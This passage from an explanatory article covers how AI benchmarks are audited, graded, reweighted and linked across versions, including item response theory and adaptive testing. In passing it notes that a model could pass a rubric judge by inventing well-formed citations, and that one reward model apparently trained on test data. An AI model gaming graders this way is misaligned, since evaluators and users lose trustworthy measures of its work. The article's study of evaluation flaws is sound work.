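|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | 0.68 |
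| Suspicious question | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | −0.68 |

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use correlations between questions to find ones that may be faulty. Evaluators normally summarise a model by its average score, which makes sense if all the questions measure one underlying ability. If they do, more able models should have a better chance on every question, and success on any two questions should be positively correlated. A negative correlation is therefore a warning sign. The researchers calculate each question's average correlation with all the others and send the questions with the lowest values to experts.

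Experts reviewed the 50 questions that the method ranked most suspicious in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where the method did best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real faults. In a Thai exam, scanning software had apparently misread the numeral 7 as 3, which removed the correct answer from the options. In a safety test, a prompt used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that wrote about an actual bird scored better. In GSM8K, the expert found 16 faulty questions that an earlier careful revision had missed.

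Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, test more directly whether strong models do worse than weak ones. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that put the difficulty of questions and the ability of test takers on one scale. In the version they use, the chance that a model with ability θ gives the answer in the key is

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

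Here b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. The chance is close to c for very weak models and d for very strong ones. On a sound question d should be near 1, but it should be near 0 if the key is wrong, because strong models learn to avoid the answer in the key.

For a four-option question with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.25, the two cases look like this.

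| | Weak model (θ = −2) | Strong model (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of matching a correct key (d = 1) | 34% | 91% |
| Chance of matching a wrong key (d = 0) | 22% | 3% |

A weak model's failure is little evidence of whether the key is correct. A strong model has a 9% chance of failing if the key is correct and a 97% chance if it is wrong, so several such failures are strong evidence that the key is wrong. Land and Bikel fit both versions to the answers of many models and flag the question if the version with d = 0 fits better.

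They applied this to 114 models and seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4 judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong labels, compared with 91.5% when they ranked questions by disagreement among the ten strongest models. This advantage is modest, and the true error rates are uncertain because the judgments came from GPT-5.4, which used the opinions of several strong models. A misconception that strong models share could therefore cause a correct label to be flagged and then judged wrong.

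The method also misses many faults. It flagged 874 of about 19,000 questions, and 81% of these were wrong or had no single best answer. Only 3% of the unflagged questions were faulty in these ways, but they were so numerous that they included roughly two-fifths of all the bad questions. One reason is that a question can be faulty without reversing the usual pattern, for example if both options are correct.

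All of these statistics depend on the choice of models. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a method in which six models answer each question 20 times, and its diagnoses apply only to those models. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations and adding new models every quarter. With only six models, as in the invented example, chance could easily produce a negative correlation. A sound question can also have a negative correlation if it tests a different skill from the rest, so a person should decide what to do with each question that has one.

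Language models can also help with that stage. Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the first 100 GSM8K questions with their answer keys and some sample answers. About 30 of the questions had faults, nearly all of them in the grading. o1's fault reports were correct 98% of the time.

How useful language models are for finding faulty questions depends on their instructions. *BenchMarker* (2026) uses them to check multiple-choice tests for contamination, shortcuts and poor writing, and they found at least one flaw in 84% of the MMLU questions they examined. The flawed questions were about as difficult for models as the others. A checklist this broad may help people write better questions, but it doesn't identify which answer keys need correcting.

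Faulty questions are worth recording after an evaluator removes them, because a model that agrees with their wrong answer keys may have trained on them. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that rates other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have trained on the test data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to this kind of benchmark.

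### Correcting a test without favouring a model

A revised ranking can be unfair even if every correction is right. Suppose that two models each solve 400 of 500 tasks, but the grader wrongly rejects 20 solutions from each, on different tasks. Both score 76%. If the evaluator reviews only the tasks that the first model was marked as failing, its score rises to 80% while the other model's stays at 76%.

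OpenAI's audit selected tasks in this way, covering only those that its own model o3 often failed. This is an efficient way to find tests that are too strict, and most of the faults would lower the scores of other companies' models too. Reviewing only failures will therefore tend to raise scores, but it can't find tasks that o3 passed with a bad solution. *SWE-ABS* looked for errors of that sort, and its stricter checks lowered the leading scores, as reviewing only successes will tend to do.

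The Decoder also notes that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to call the benchmark contaminated, because contamination can make rival models look better than they are. The audit's examples are detailed enough for outsiders to check, so any such motive matters less than it would for a private test.

FrontierMath's corrections in January 2026 are harder to judge from outside. Epoch AI listed only OpenAI models as solving the two corrected problems, and OpenAI funds the benchmark. This may be because OpenAI's models were the strongest at the time. But the changelog doesn't explain how the faults were found, and Epoch AI re-ran the misworded problem only on models that had scored above 10%, so a weaker model that could have solved it lost the chance to gain about two points.

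The statistics described above are little help against this kind of bias. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) explicitly covers only questions that are bad for test takers in general, not those that are unfair to a particular group. To find unfair questions, an evaluator can compare models from different developers that have similar overall scores. If one developer's models do much worse on a question, the grader may be rejecting the way they format their answers.

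A fair procedure would control how the evaluator selects questions, who judges them and which models get new scores.

1. Set the rule for selecting questions in advance. Use answers from many developers' models, and add a random sample that includes questions the models got right.
2. Hide the models' names and results from the reviewers. Have two people judge each question separately, and a third settle any disagreement.
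3. Release all the corrections together and score every model again, including the weak ones.
4. Publish the old and new scores, along with the number of corrections that helped or hurt each developer's models.

The random sample also gives an estimate of how many errors remain. If reviewers find no faults in 50 randomly chosen unflagged questions, the error rate among unflagged questions could still be as high as 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 questions with no faults.

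The June audit of FrontierMath met some of these conditions. It covered all tiers rather than one model's failures, and Epoch AI released the corrections together and kept the old version available. But according to backlist, Epoch AI initially published new scores for only some notable models, with Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT Pro models to follow.

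## When should the scoring and the mix of tasks change?

A sound question with a correct answer key can still give a misleading score if the grader doesn't suit the task. A few lines of code can grade an answer that is a letter or a number. But people now also ask models to write reports, change software and run business processes, all of which can be done acceptably in many ways.

### What each kind of grader misses

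Exact matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it depends on finding the answer in the text. When Artificial Analysis marks multiple-choice questions, its program looks for "Answer:" and a letter, then tries eight fallback patterns. One of them accepts any letter that follows "answer is", so if a model wrote "the answer is debatable", the program could count that as choosing option D.

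For short open answers, a language model can check whether the response means the same as the key. The grading model's instructions are then part of the test. To grade answers to a mathematics competition, Artificial Analysis used a prompt from OpenAI whose examples count 3245/5 and 649 as different answers, even though they are equal, because the prompt allows only trivial simplifications. The prompt for Humanity's Last Exam tells the grader not to solve the problem itself, so the grader will follow the answer key even when the key is wrong.

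Program checks suit work that leaves a result a computer can inspect. AutomationBench-AA tests agents on office tasks in simulated versions of Gmail, Salesforce and other applications. Its checks include objectives, which the agent must make true, and guardrails, which are true at the start and must stay true. The program inspects only the final state, so agents can reach that state in any way, but the program misses any damage that no check covers.

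A maintainer, the person who looks after a software project, may also reject code that works. In *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, 杨 (2026) explains that a change may be too broad, ignore the project's style or risk breaking something else. FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark from the company Cognition, tries to test for these problems. Its 132 tasks combine automated tests with a list of criteria, and an attempt that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero. Maintainers helped to build the benchmark. 杨 reports that they also grade the attempts, but according to Artificial Analysis, the tests and a language model do the grading.

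Rubrics, which are lists of criteria, break the judgment of a long answer into smaller judgments. GDP.pdf, which tests models on questions about long professional documents, has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks. The judge, a language model, sees the task, the answer and one criterion at a time, but not the document. This keeps each verdict simple, but an answer can meet every criterion and still contain a false statement that none of them covers.

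AA-Briefcase, a test built around business projects that last several weeks, has a similar gap. Its judge can't open the sources that a report cites, so the judge is instructed to check that citations are present, specific and well formed. A model could invent a citation in the right format and pass, unless another criterion covers the fact itself. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test that Artificial Analysis runs, reduces this risk by giving zero to any task with a serious invented claim. Longer answers also have more chances to meet a criterion, so Artificial Analysis adjusts scores for length on HealthBench, a medical test.

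It is often easier to say which of two reports is better than to write down in advance what a good one contains. AA-Briefcase therefore also has judges compare pairs of reports for depth of analysis and for presentation. A statistical model turns the wins into ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first should win a share of comparisons equal to

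1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was about 85 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Briefcase, which corresponds to winning 62% of comparisons. The rating doesn't show whether either model's reports were good enough to use.

Language models do most of this judging, and they may favor work by models from their own company. AA-Briefcase uses panels of three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A single judge decides all the verdicts on a given criterion, so that the standard is the same for every model. Using a panel reduces the effect of any one judge's biases, but it can't correct a bias that all three share, such as one toward polished prose.

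### The same answers under different scoring rules

Even if every verdict is right, evaluators have to decide how to combine them. Suppose an answer is graded on 12 criteria and has a 0.92 probability of meeting each one, independently of the others. The average criterion score is 92%, but the chance of meeting all 12 is 0.92¹², or 37%.

GDP.pdf has an average of about 13 criteria per task, and its main score counts only answers that meet all of them. GPT-6 Astra scored 33.2% in September. If the criteria were independent and equally hard, that score would mean the model met each one about 92% of the time. But one misreading of a document can cause several failures in the same answer, so the same number of failures affects fewer answers. The real rate is therefore probably lower than 92%.

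Artificial Analysis reports that Astra scored 68.5% on AutomationBench-AA with partial credit for completed objectives, but fully completed only 41.6% of the workflows. Both scoring rules give zero if the agent breaks a guardrail. Partial credit is better for tracking progress because it registers improvements on tasks that no model can finish. The full-completion score is more useful to a company that would have to check and complete every unfinished workflow by hand.

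A scoring rule can also change what developers have reason to train for. Under plain accuracy, a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know", so a model should always guess. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, has a net score that adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and ignores questions the model declines. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly. The table compares two invented models on 100 questions. The last row applies the weights in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives 10 points for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucinations.

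| | Model that always answers | Model that often declines |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, declined | 50, 50, 0 | 45, 10, 45 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 45% |
| Net score | 0 | 35 |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 18% |
| Points towards the index, out of 15 | 5.0 | 8.6 |

With the net score, a guess raises the expected score if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. With the index, one more guess would need a chance of about 52% for the second model in the table, but more than 75% for a model with 60 right, 20 wrong and 20 declined, because a wrong answer there has a larger effect on the hallucination rate. A model that declined every question would get 5 points on the index for never hallucinating, as many as the model that answered half of them correctly. The two components are therefore easier to interpret separately.

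### Scoring for consistency

A model that usually gets an easy question right may still be unsuitable for work that nobody checks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a benchmark, released on 24 November, that gives a model credit only if it gets such questions right every time. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam rising from them.

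Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the other prompts in a family change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in total. Kelly and colleagues call this measure family pass⁴ and contrast it with family pass@4, which gives credit for succeeding at least once.

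The five best of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try, and all five had a perfect family pass@4. Their family pass⁴ ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. The stricter rule therefore separated the top models by 12 points on the same questions, where single-try scores only two points apart and near the ceiling would usually mean the test is saturated. Family pass⁴ scores are also noisier because there are only 136 families, and a score of 92.4% has a standard error of about 2.3 points.

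The strict score also helps show where mistakes occur. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try. If its mistakes had been random, it would have had a perfect record on only 70% of families (0.978¹⁶), but it had one on 92.4%, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few families. Across all the models, visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) notes that 79 of the 136 families include images. Someone who uses a model only for text may therefore see fewer failures than the overall score suggests.

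Each family was built from a seed prompt that at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had got wrong at least once in four attempts, so the scores don't show how often models fail at ordinary easy questions. A person might not score 100% either. Faisal reports that people averaged 90.8% on the seed prompts, although at least three of the four raters answered each one correctly. If a person had an independent 90.8% chance of getting each answer right, they would get all 16 right only 21% of the time. People's mistakes probably cluster too, which would make the real figure higher, but a fair comparison would need people to take the test under the same rule.

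### Why people change their criteria as they read

Rubrics work best when people know what they want before they see any answers, but *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) found that they often don't. The researchers built a tool that helps developers write criteria and check them against their own grades, and studied nine practitioners as they used it. The practitioners revised their criteria while grading, which the researchers call criteria drift, because people work out some of their criteria only by grading outputs.

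A company might start by grading summaries of customer complaints on whether they state the refund the customer wants. After a dozen summaries, a reviewer finds one that gives an amount although the customer never asked for a refund, and rewrites the criterion to cover such cases. Some summaries that passed earlier might fail under the new wording, so the first dozen grades are no longer comparable with the later ones.

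Some drift in the criteria is useful, since the reviewer's second criterion is better than the first. It becomes a problem when grades given under the old criteria stay in the data, or when the evaluator can see which models a new criterion will help. An evaluator can avoid both problems by revising the criteria on a pilot set of answers with the models' names removed, then grading the pilot set again with the final version. If the criteria must change once the test is in use, the evaluator should give the rubric a new version number and regrade every model's answers with it.

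When a language model grader and a reviewer disagree, the model may be wrong, or the reviewer may no longer be applying the criterion as written. In the second case, changing the grader's prompt won't help until the reviewers agree on what the criterion should be.

### How to replace a grader

An overall agreement rate isn't enough to justify replacing a grader. Suppose that people mark 160 of a model's 200 answers correct. The old grader's only mistakes are rejecting 10 of the correct answers, and the new grader's only mistakes are accepting 10 of the wrong ones. Both agree with people on 95% of the answers, but the old grader gives the model a score of 75% and the new one gives it 85%.

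A safer procedure has four steps.

1. Collect a sample of stored answers from strong and weak models by several developers. Have two people mark each one blind, as when reviewing answer keys, and hide the graders' verdicts from them too.
2. Run both graders on all the stored answers. If the verdicts are simply right or wrong, only the answers on which the graders disagree can show which grader is better, so add as many of those as possible to the human-labelled sample. Include some on which they agree, to find mistakes that they share.
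3. Count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately for each developer's models. A grader that is more accurate overall may still favour its own family.
4. If the new grader is better, use it to score all the old answers again, and publish both sets of scores. Running the models again at the same time would mix the effect of the new grader with ordinary variation between runs.

On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three older graders with GPT-5.6 Luna, which it chose for its strong agreement with human judgment. The new grader marked Humanity's Last Exam, AA-Omniscience and AA-LCR, which tests models on long documents. Most models' scores on the Intelligence Index changed by less than a point, and the largest change was a rise of 2.7 points for Muse Spark 1.2.

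The three tests made up only 30% of the index, so if the new grader caused all of that rise, Muse Spark's scores on them must have risen by an average of nine points. The same update changed the tasks and grading of a customer-service test worth another 14%, so the index alone can't show how much of the rise came from the new grader.

Evaluators don't always choose when to replace a grader. Artificial Analysis had to switch graders twice in the first half of 2026 because the Google model it was using was being discontinued. Evaluators can't run a discontinued grader on new answers, so they should compare it with its successor while it is still available and keep its old verdicts. A grader with downloadable weights avoids the problem, though it may be less accurate.

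### The Artificial Analysis index from January to October 2026

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of several benchmarks, so Artificial Analysis can change the tests as well as the graders. It did both repeatedly in 2026, and the table shows the main changes. Category weights are listed in the order agents, coding, general and science. The last column shows how much of the index came from tests with private questions or answers.

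| Version | Removed | Added or upgraded | Category weights, % | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | 25, 25, 25, 25 | Not stated |
| 4.1, June | IFBench | Newer versions of GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench and τ-Bench | 34, 24, 18, 24 | About 20% |
| 4.2, September | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | 30, 20, 30, 20 | 40% |
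| 4.3, September | τ³-Banking | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 30, 20, 30, 20 | 45% |
| 5.0, October | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, harder or cleaned versions of CritPt and AA-Omniscience | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 60% |

The January version moved the index away from examination questions. VentureBeat noted that AI companies had long cited the three dropped tests in their marketing. The newsletter article *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes the change as a shift from saturated knowledge tests to harder business tests. The largest addition of this kind was GDPval-AA, in which models produce files such as reports and spreadsheets for tasks from 44 occupations.

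In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave tests of agents more weight in its index and dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, because it no longer separated the leading models. In September, it dropped GPQA Diamond for the same reason. It said that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major model releases, but that progress had become too fast to wait for version 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

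These changes included several fixes to grading. SciCode, a test of scientific programming, had failed correct programs that took longer than 60 seconds, so Artificial Analysis raised the limit to 300 seconds. It also corrected answer keys in AA-LCR. The updated grader for τ³-Banking, the customer-service test, fixed errors in marking agents that recovered after something went wrong. An update in November improved the grading of CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, and Artificial Analysis regraded all models' answers.

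The revisions changed what the scores meant. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on the index in August and 51 on version 4.3 the following month, although the model was the same. The later tests were harder and were weighted differently.

### Technical reasons and the evaluator's discretion

Some of these changes need little justification. If a grader rejects correct programs because they are slow, the evaluator should fix it, whichever models benefit. Outsiders can also check evidence of saturation in the published scores.

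The evaluator has more freedom in deciding what to do about a saturated test. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced CritPt with 40 of the new version's 70 problems, leaving out the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the subset and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both solved all of the other 30, they would score about 84% and 78% on the full 70. Removing the easy problems therefore almost doubles the gap between the two models, and so almost doubles CritPt's influence on their ranking, even though its weight in the index stayed at 10%. It also hides any failures by weaker models on the easy problems.

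Converting ratings into percentages has a similar effect. For the index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from a model's AA-Briefcase rating and divides by 2,000. AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, so Astra's 85-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol adds about 0.6 points to its index score. Dividing by 1,000 would double that.

The category weights depend even more on judgment. Coding's weight fell from 24% to 20% in September, then rose to 25% in October. People's use of AI may have changed during those weeks, but it is very unlikely to have followed that pattern. GDPval-AA had the largest weight of any test in June, at 20%. Its weight was halved in September, and it was removed from the index in October. The changelog gives no reason for removing GDPval-AA, SciCode or AA-LCR. All three used public questions, so the wish for more private tests may have been part of the reason.

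Artificial Analysis wants private tests because they make it harder for developers to tune models to the index. That doesn't settle whether private tests are more trustworthy, and the firm again uses its own discretion in choosing which ones to include. Two of the five private tests in version 5, AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, are the firm's own, and together they make up 30% of the index.

A change in the mix can also alter how far open-weight models, which others can download, appear to trail the best model. The best model's lead over the best open-weight one grew from three points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5. 杨 links this to the private questions and the greater weight on long tasks for agents. But the biggest gaps were on two public tests, so the wider lead does not show that the open models had been doing well on leaked questions. On HLE-Diamond, the refined version of Humanity's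 Last Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 37%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, they scored 59% and 34%. Given their weights, these two tests account for almost seven of the 12 points.

### Letting a formula set the weights

An evaluator can reduce this discretion by calculating the weights. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* combines published scores for 288 models on 452 benchmarks. Each benchmark's weight is

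w = discrimination × coverage × recency.

Discrimination measures how widely the ten best models of the past year are spread on the benchmark. Coverage is the share of recent models with a published score, and recency is higher if the newest models have one. Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and the weight is their product, so a low value on any of them greatly reduces it. For example, a benchmark with 0.9 for discrimination, 0.2 for coverage and 0.3 for recency has a weight of only 0.054.

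The scheme needs such weights because it uses Elo ratings, which treat each benchmark as a series of contests between pairs of models. A win by 0.1 points normally counts as much as a win by 30. In this scheme, the weight multiplies the change in rating after each contest, so a win that would ordinarily add 16 points to a model's rating adds less than one point when the weight is 0.054.

A weighted average like the Intelligence Index already limits the influence of a test on which the leading models score almost the same. If their scores are within one point of each other on a test worth 6%, the test can move their totals apart by at most 0.06 points. Keeping GPQA Diamond would therefore have distorted the ranking at the top very little. The stronger reason to drop it was that its 6% could go to a test on which the leaders still differed.

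Automatic weights are consistent and hard to adjust in favour of one model, but they would have prevented some of the more useful changes to the index. Artificial Analysis gave FrontierCode 2.0 a weight of 15% on the day Cognition launched it. The formula gives no weight to a benchmark with fewer than three recent scores, and the weight of any other benchmark depends partly on how many developers report it. The paper acknowledges that a specialised compliance test could therefore get too little weight, even if it closely matched a bank's work.

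The formula also doesn't account for why scores differ. If one leading model has trained on the questions, or the grader rejects the way another formats its answers, the spread grows and the benchmark may gain weight. People still choose the one-year window and the number of top models, and they assign benchmarks to 41 types of work activity. A benchmark that fits several activities counts in each.

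An evaluator who sets the weights by judgment can base them on records of what people use models for. Publishing the ranking under several reasonable sets of weights would show readers how much it depends on them. In version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57. Moving FrontierCode's 15% weight to Terminal-Bench-Science would shift the comparison by 1.2 points in Astra's favour, enough to erase a one-point lead.

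## How can models be compared when they answered different questions?

When an evaluator revises a test, some models have scores only on the old questions and others only on the new ones. Comparing their averages can rank them wrongly, because a weak model may score higher on an easy version than a strong model does on a hard one. The same problem arises when developers report different benchmarks. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, found in simulations that averages gave misleading rankings when each system had answered only some of the items and the items varied widely in difficulty.

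School examiners face the same problem when pupils sit different papers. They usually use item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of the questions as well as the ability of the pupils, so they can allow for one paper being harder than another. Land and Bikel used the same method to find wrong answer keys.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

In the two-parameter version of the theory, which leaves out Land and Bikel's extra terms for guessing and wrong keys, the chance that a model answers an item correctly is

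P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

As before, θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. When θ equals b, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

Suppose a is 1.5 for every item. A model with an ability of 0 would get 82% on items of difficulty −1, while a model with an ability of 1 would get 50% on items of difficulty 1. The first model's average would be 32 points higher, although the second model is stronger. An evaluator who knows the difficulties can work out the abilities from the scores and rank the models correctly.

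To estimate the difficulties, the evaluator collects right and wrong answers from many models and finds the values of θ, a and b that best fit them. The answers alone don't fix the zero point of the scale, because the formula depends only on θ − b, so adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Evaluators commonly set the average ability to zero. But if two versions of a test are calibrated on different models, their zero points may differ, and ability estimates from the two versions can't be compared directly.

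Ability isn't quite the same as accuracy. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates if they fail items with different discrimination. In the simpler one-parameter version, all items have the same discrimination, so models that answer the same items and get the same number right always get the same ability estimate. Readers therefore need to know which version an evaluator used.

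### Choosing the next question

The formula also shows which items are worth asking. An item's information, a²P(1 − P), measures how much the answer narrows down the estimate of a model's ability. For a model with an ability of 1 and items with a = 1.5, an item of difficulty 1 gives 0.56, about 23 times as much as the 0.024 from an item of difficulty −2. The model has a 99% chance of getting the easier item right, so a correct answer reveals almost nothing.

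The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. Reducing it to 0.3 would take 20 well-matched items or about 450 easy ones.

An adaptive test uses this to give each model different questions from a bank of items whose difficulty is already known.

1. Start with an item of average difficulty and an ability estimate of 0.
2. Update the estimate after the model answers. If the model gets an item of difficulty 0 right, the estimate might rise to 0.49.
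3. Choose the unused item with the most information at the new estimate, which here means one with a difficulty near 0.49. If the model gets it wrong, the estimate falls to 0.13.
4. Repeat until the test has used its budget of items or the standard error is small enough.

These estimates assume that a = 1.5 for both items and that, before the test, abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Without the second assumption, the estimate would be infinite after one correct answer.

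### Fluid Benchmarking

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied this loop to models during pretraining, when developers test them repeatedly and their ability changes quickly. They calibrated the items with the answers of 102 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They used six benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU, TruthfulQA, ARC Challenge (school science), and HellaSwag and WinoGrande (both everyday reasoning).

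They then tested six other models, with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters, each at 61 to 94 points during its training. To judge validity, they used results on one benchmark to predict a model's rank on another that measures a similar ability (ARC Challenge and MMLU are one such pair), and counted how many places the prediction was off. To judge noise, they added up the sizes of all the rises and falls in a model's training curve and divided by its overall change, so a curve that rises steadily scores about 1.

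The table compares Fluid Benchmarking with random samples of items, scored either by accuracy or by estimated ability. Lower is better throughout.

| Measure | Method | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted rank | Random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| | Random items, ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
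| Noise in the training curve | Random items, accuracy | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| | Random items, ability | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement in predicted rank comes from scoring models by ability instead of accuracy, but that improvement nearly disappears with 500 items. Choosing items adaptively mainly reduces noise, and still halves it with 500 items. On MMLU, Fluid Benchmarking predicted rank better and with less noise than random sampling, using a fiftieth of the items.

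The researchers also compared Fluid Benchmarking with published methods for making a test shorter or harder. The closest of these was metabench, which uses item response theory to pick one fixed set of items. At an average of 143 items per benchmark, the error in predicted rank was 8.7 places for metabench and 8.6 for Fluid Benchmarking, while the noise score was 17.9 for metabench and 5.5 for Fluid Benchmarking. A developer who only wants to rank finished models would therefore gain little from adaptive selection, but one monitoring a training run would gain a lot.

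Fluid Benchmarking also avoids most faulty items, because strong and weak models tend to do about equally well on them, so these items have low discrimination. On average, a random set of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled items, and an adaptive set contained 0.01. This reduces their effect on the score, but the faulty items stay in the item bank until somebody corrects them.

### Tests on more and newer models

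Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a similar system, ATLAS, with answers from more than 3,000 models, and described it in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*. ATLAS gives each model at least 30 items, then stops when the standard error of its estimate is low enough or the model has answered 500. On HellaSwag, it used an average of 41 items from a bank of about 5,600. Its estimates differed from those based on the whole bank by an average of 0.157, on a scale where most models fall between −3 and 3.

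To check whether a calibration lasts, they calibrated ARC with models released before May 2024 and tested it on later ones. With the strictest stopping rule, the average error was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. This 50% increase is tolerable, but the models were all open and from a single year, and they differ far less from each other than from the leading models of late 2026.

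Researchers have since used these methods on safety tests. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies Fluid Benchmarking's selection rule. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes a calibration with 192 models and more than 5,000 questions from eight benchmarks. In that calibration, 1% to 3% of the questions were enough to predict a model's results on the full set, though such a prediction is useful only if the full set is a sound test.

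There is less evidence about the strongest models of 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), fitted the one-parameter version to 35 models and 16 benchmarks when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. CAISI didn't choose questions adaptively. DeepSeek had attempted only some of the 285 challenges in a cybersecurity test, and CAISI used the method to estimate its score on all of them as 32%.

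### Joining two versions of a test

Adaptive tests draw items from one bank with one scale. A new version of a test has new items, so an evaluator has to connect the new scale to the old one, which is called linking. For this, the two versions must have items in common or have been taken by some of the same models.

Suppose the spring and autumn versions of a test share three items, called anchor items. The evaluator fits the one-parameter formula to each version separately, with a = 1, and sets the average ability of each season's models to zero.

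| Anchor item | Difficulty in spring | Difficulty in autumn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The items haven't changed, but they look easier in autumn because the autumn models are better on average. Their estimated difficulties are 0.8 lower on average, so the evaluator adds 0.8 to every autumn ability and difficulty. A new model with an autumn ability of 0.5 therefore has an ability of 1.3 on the spring scale, 0.3 higher than a spring model with an ability of 1.0. On an item of difficulty 1.0, the new model would have a 57% chance of success, compared with 50% for the spring model. If the anchors' difficulties were also more spread out in one season than in the other, the evaluator would have to rescale the autumn values as well as shift them.

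A leaderboard that combines several benchmarks can use a whole benchmark as an anchor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) suggests using BIG-Bench this way because two versions of a leaderboard both included a form of it.

Another approach, described by Habba, Itzhak and colleagues in *Growing Pains*, keeps the difficulty estimates for old questions fixed. They first calibrate a few datasets, such as MMLU and GSM8K, and then estimate the difficulty of each new dataset's questions without changing the earlier estimates. Published scores therefore don't change when the test grows, but any mistake in the first calibration also remains.

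### What one leaked anchor does

Now suppose that the third anchor leaked before the autumn models finished training, and nearly all of them get it right. Its autumn difficulty drops from 0.1 to −2.9, so its difference rises from 0.9 to 3.9, and the average difference rises from 0.8 to 1.8.

The new model's ability on the spring scale becomes 2.3 instead of 1.3. Every other autumn model also gains one point, including any that never saw the leaked item. Leaked anchors therefore look like progress across the whole field, which people expect from one season to the next.

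The error equals the drop in the leaked item's difficulty divided by the number of anchors, so with 30 anchors the same leak would add only 0.1. The evaluator could also use the median difference, which is still 0.8 in this example. Neither more anchors nor the median helps much if most of the anchors leaked.

It is better to test each anchor for unusual changes before relying on it. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes a suitable method for translated tests. The researchers take the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varies least between languages, use them to align the scales, and then test whether each remaining item has shifted by more than chance would explain. An evaluator could do the same with seasons instead of languages. The choice of stable items is a weak point, because items that all leaked together would look stable relative to one another.

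A leak can also raise the estimated chance that a weak model would get an item right, which normally represents guessing. In an experiment in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (2023), researchers put some test items and their answers into the text that models saw before the test, and this estimate rose significantly for those items.

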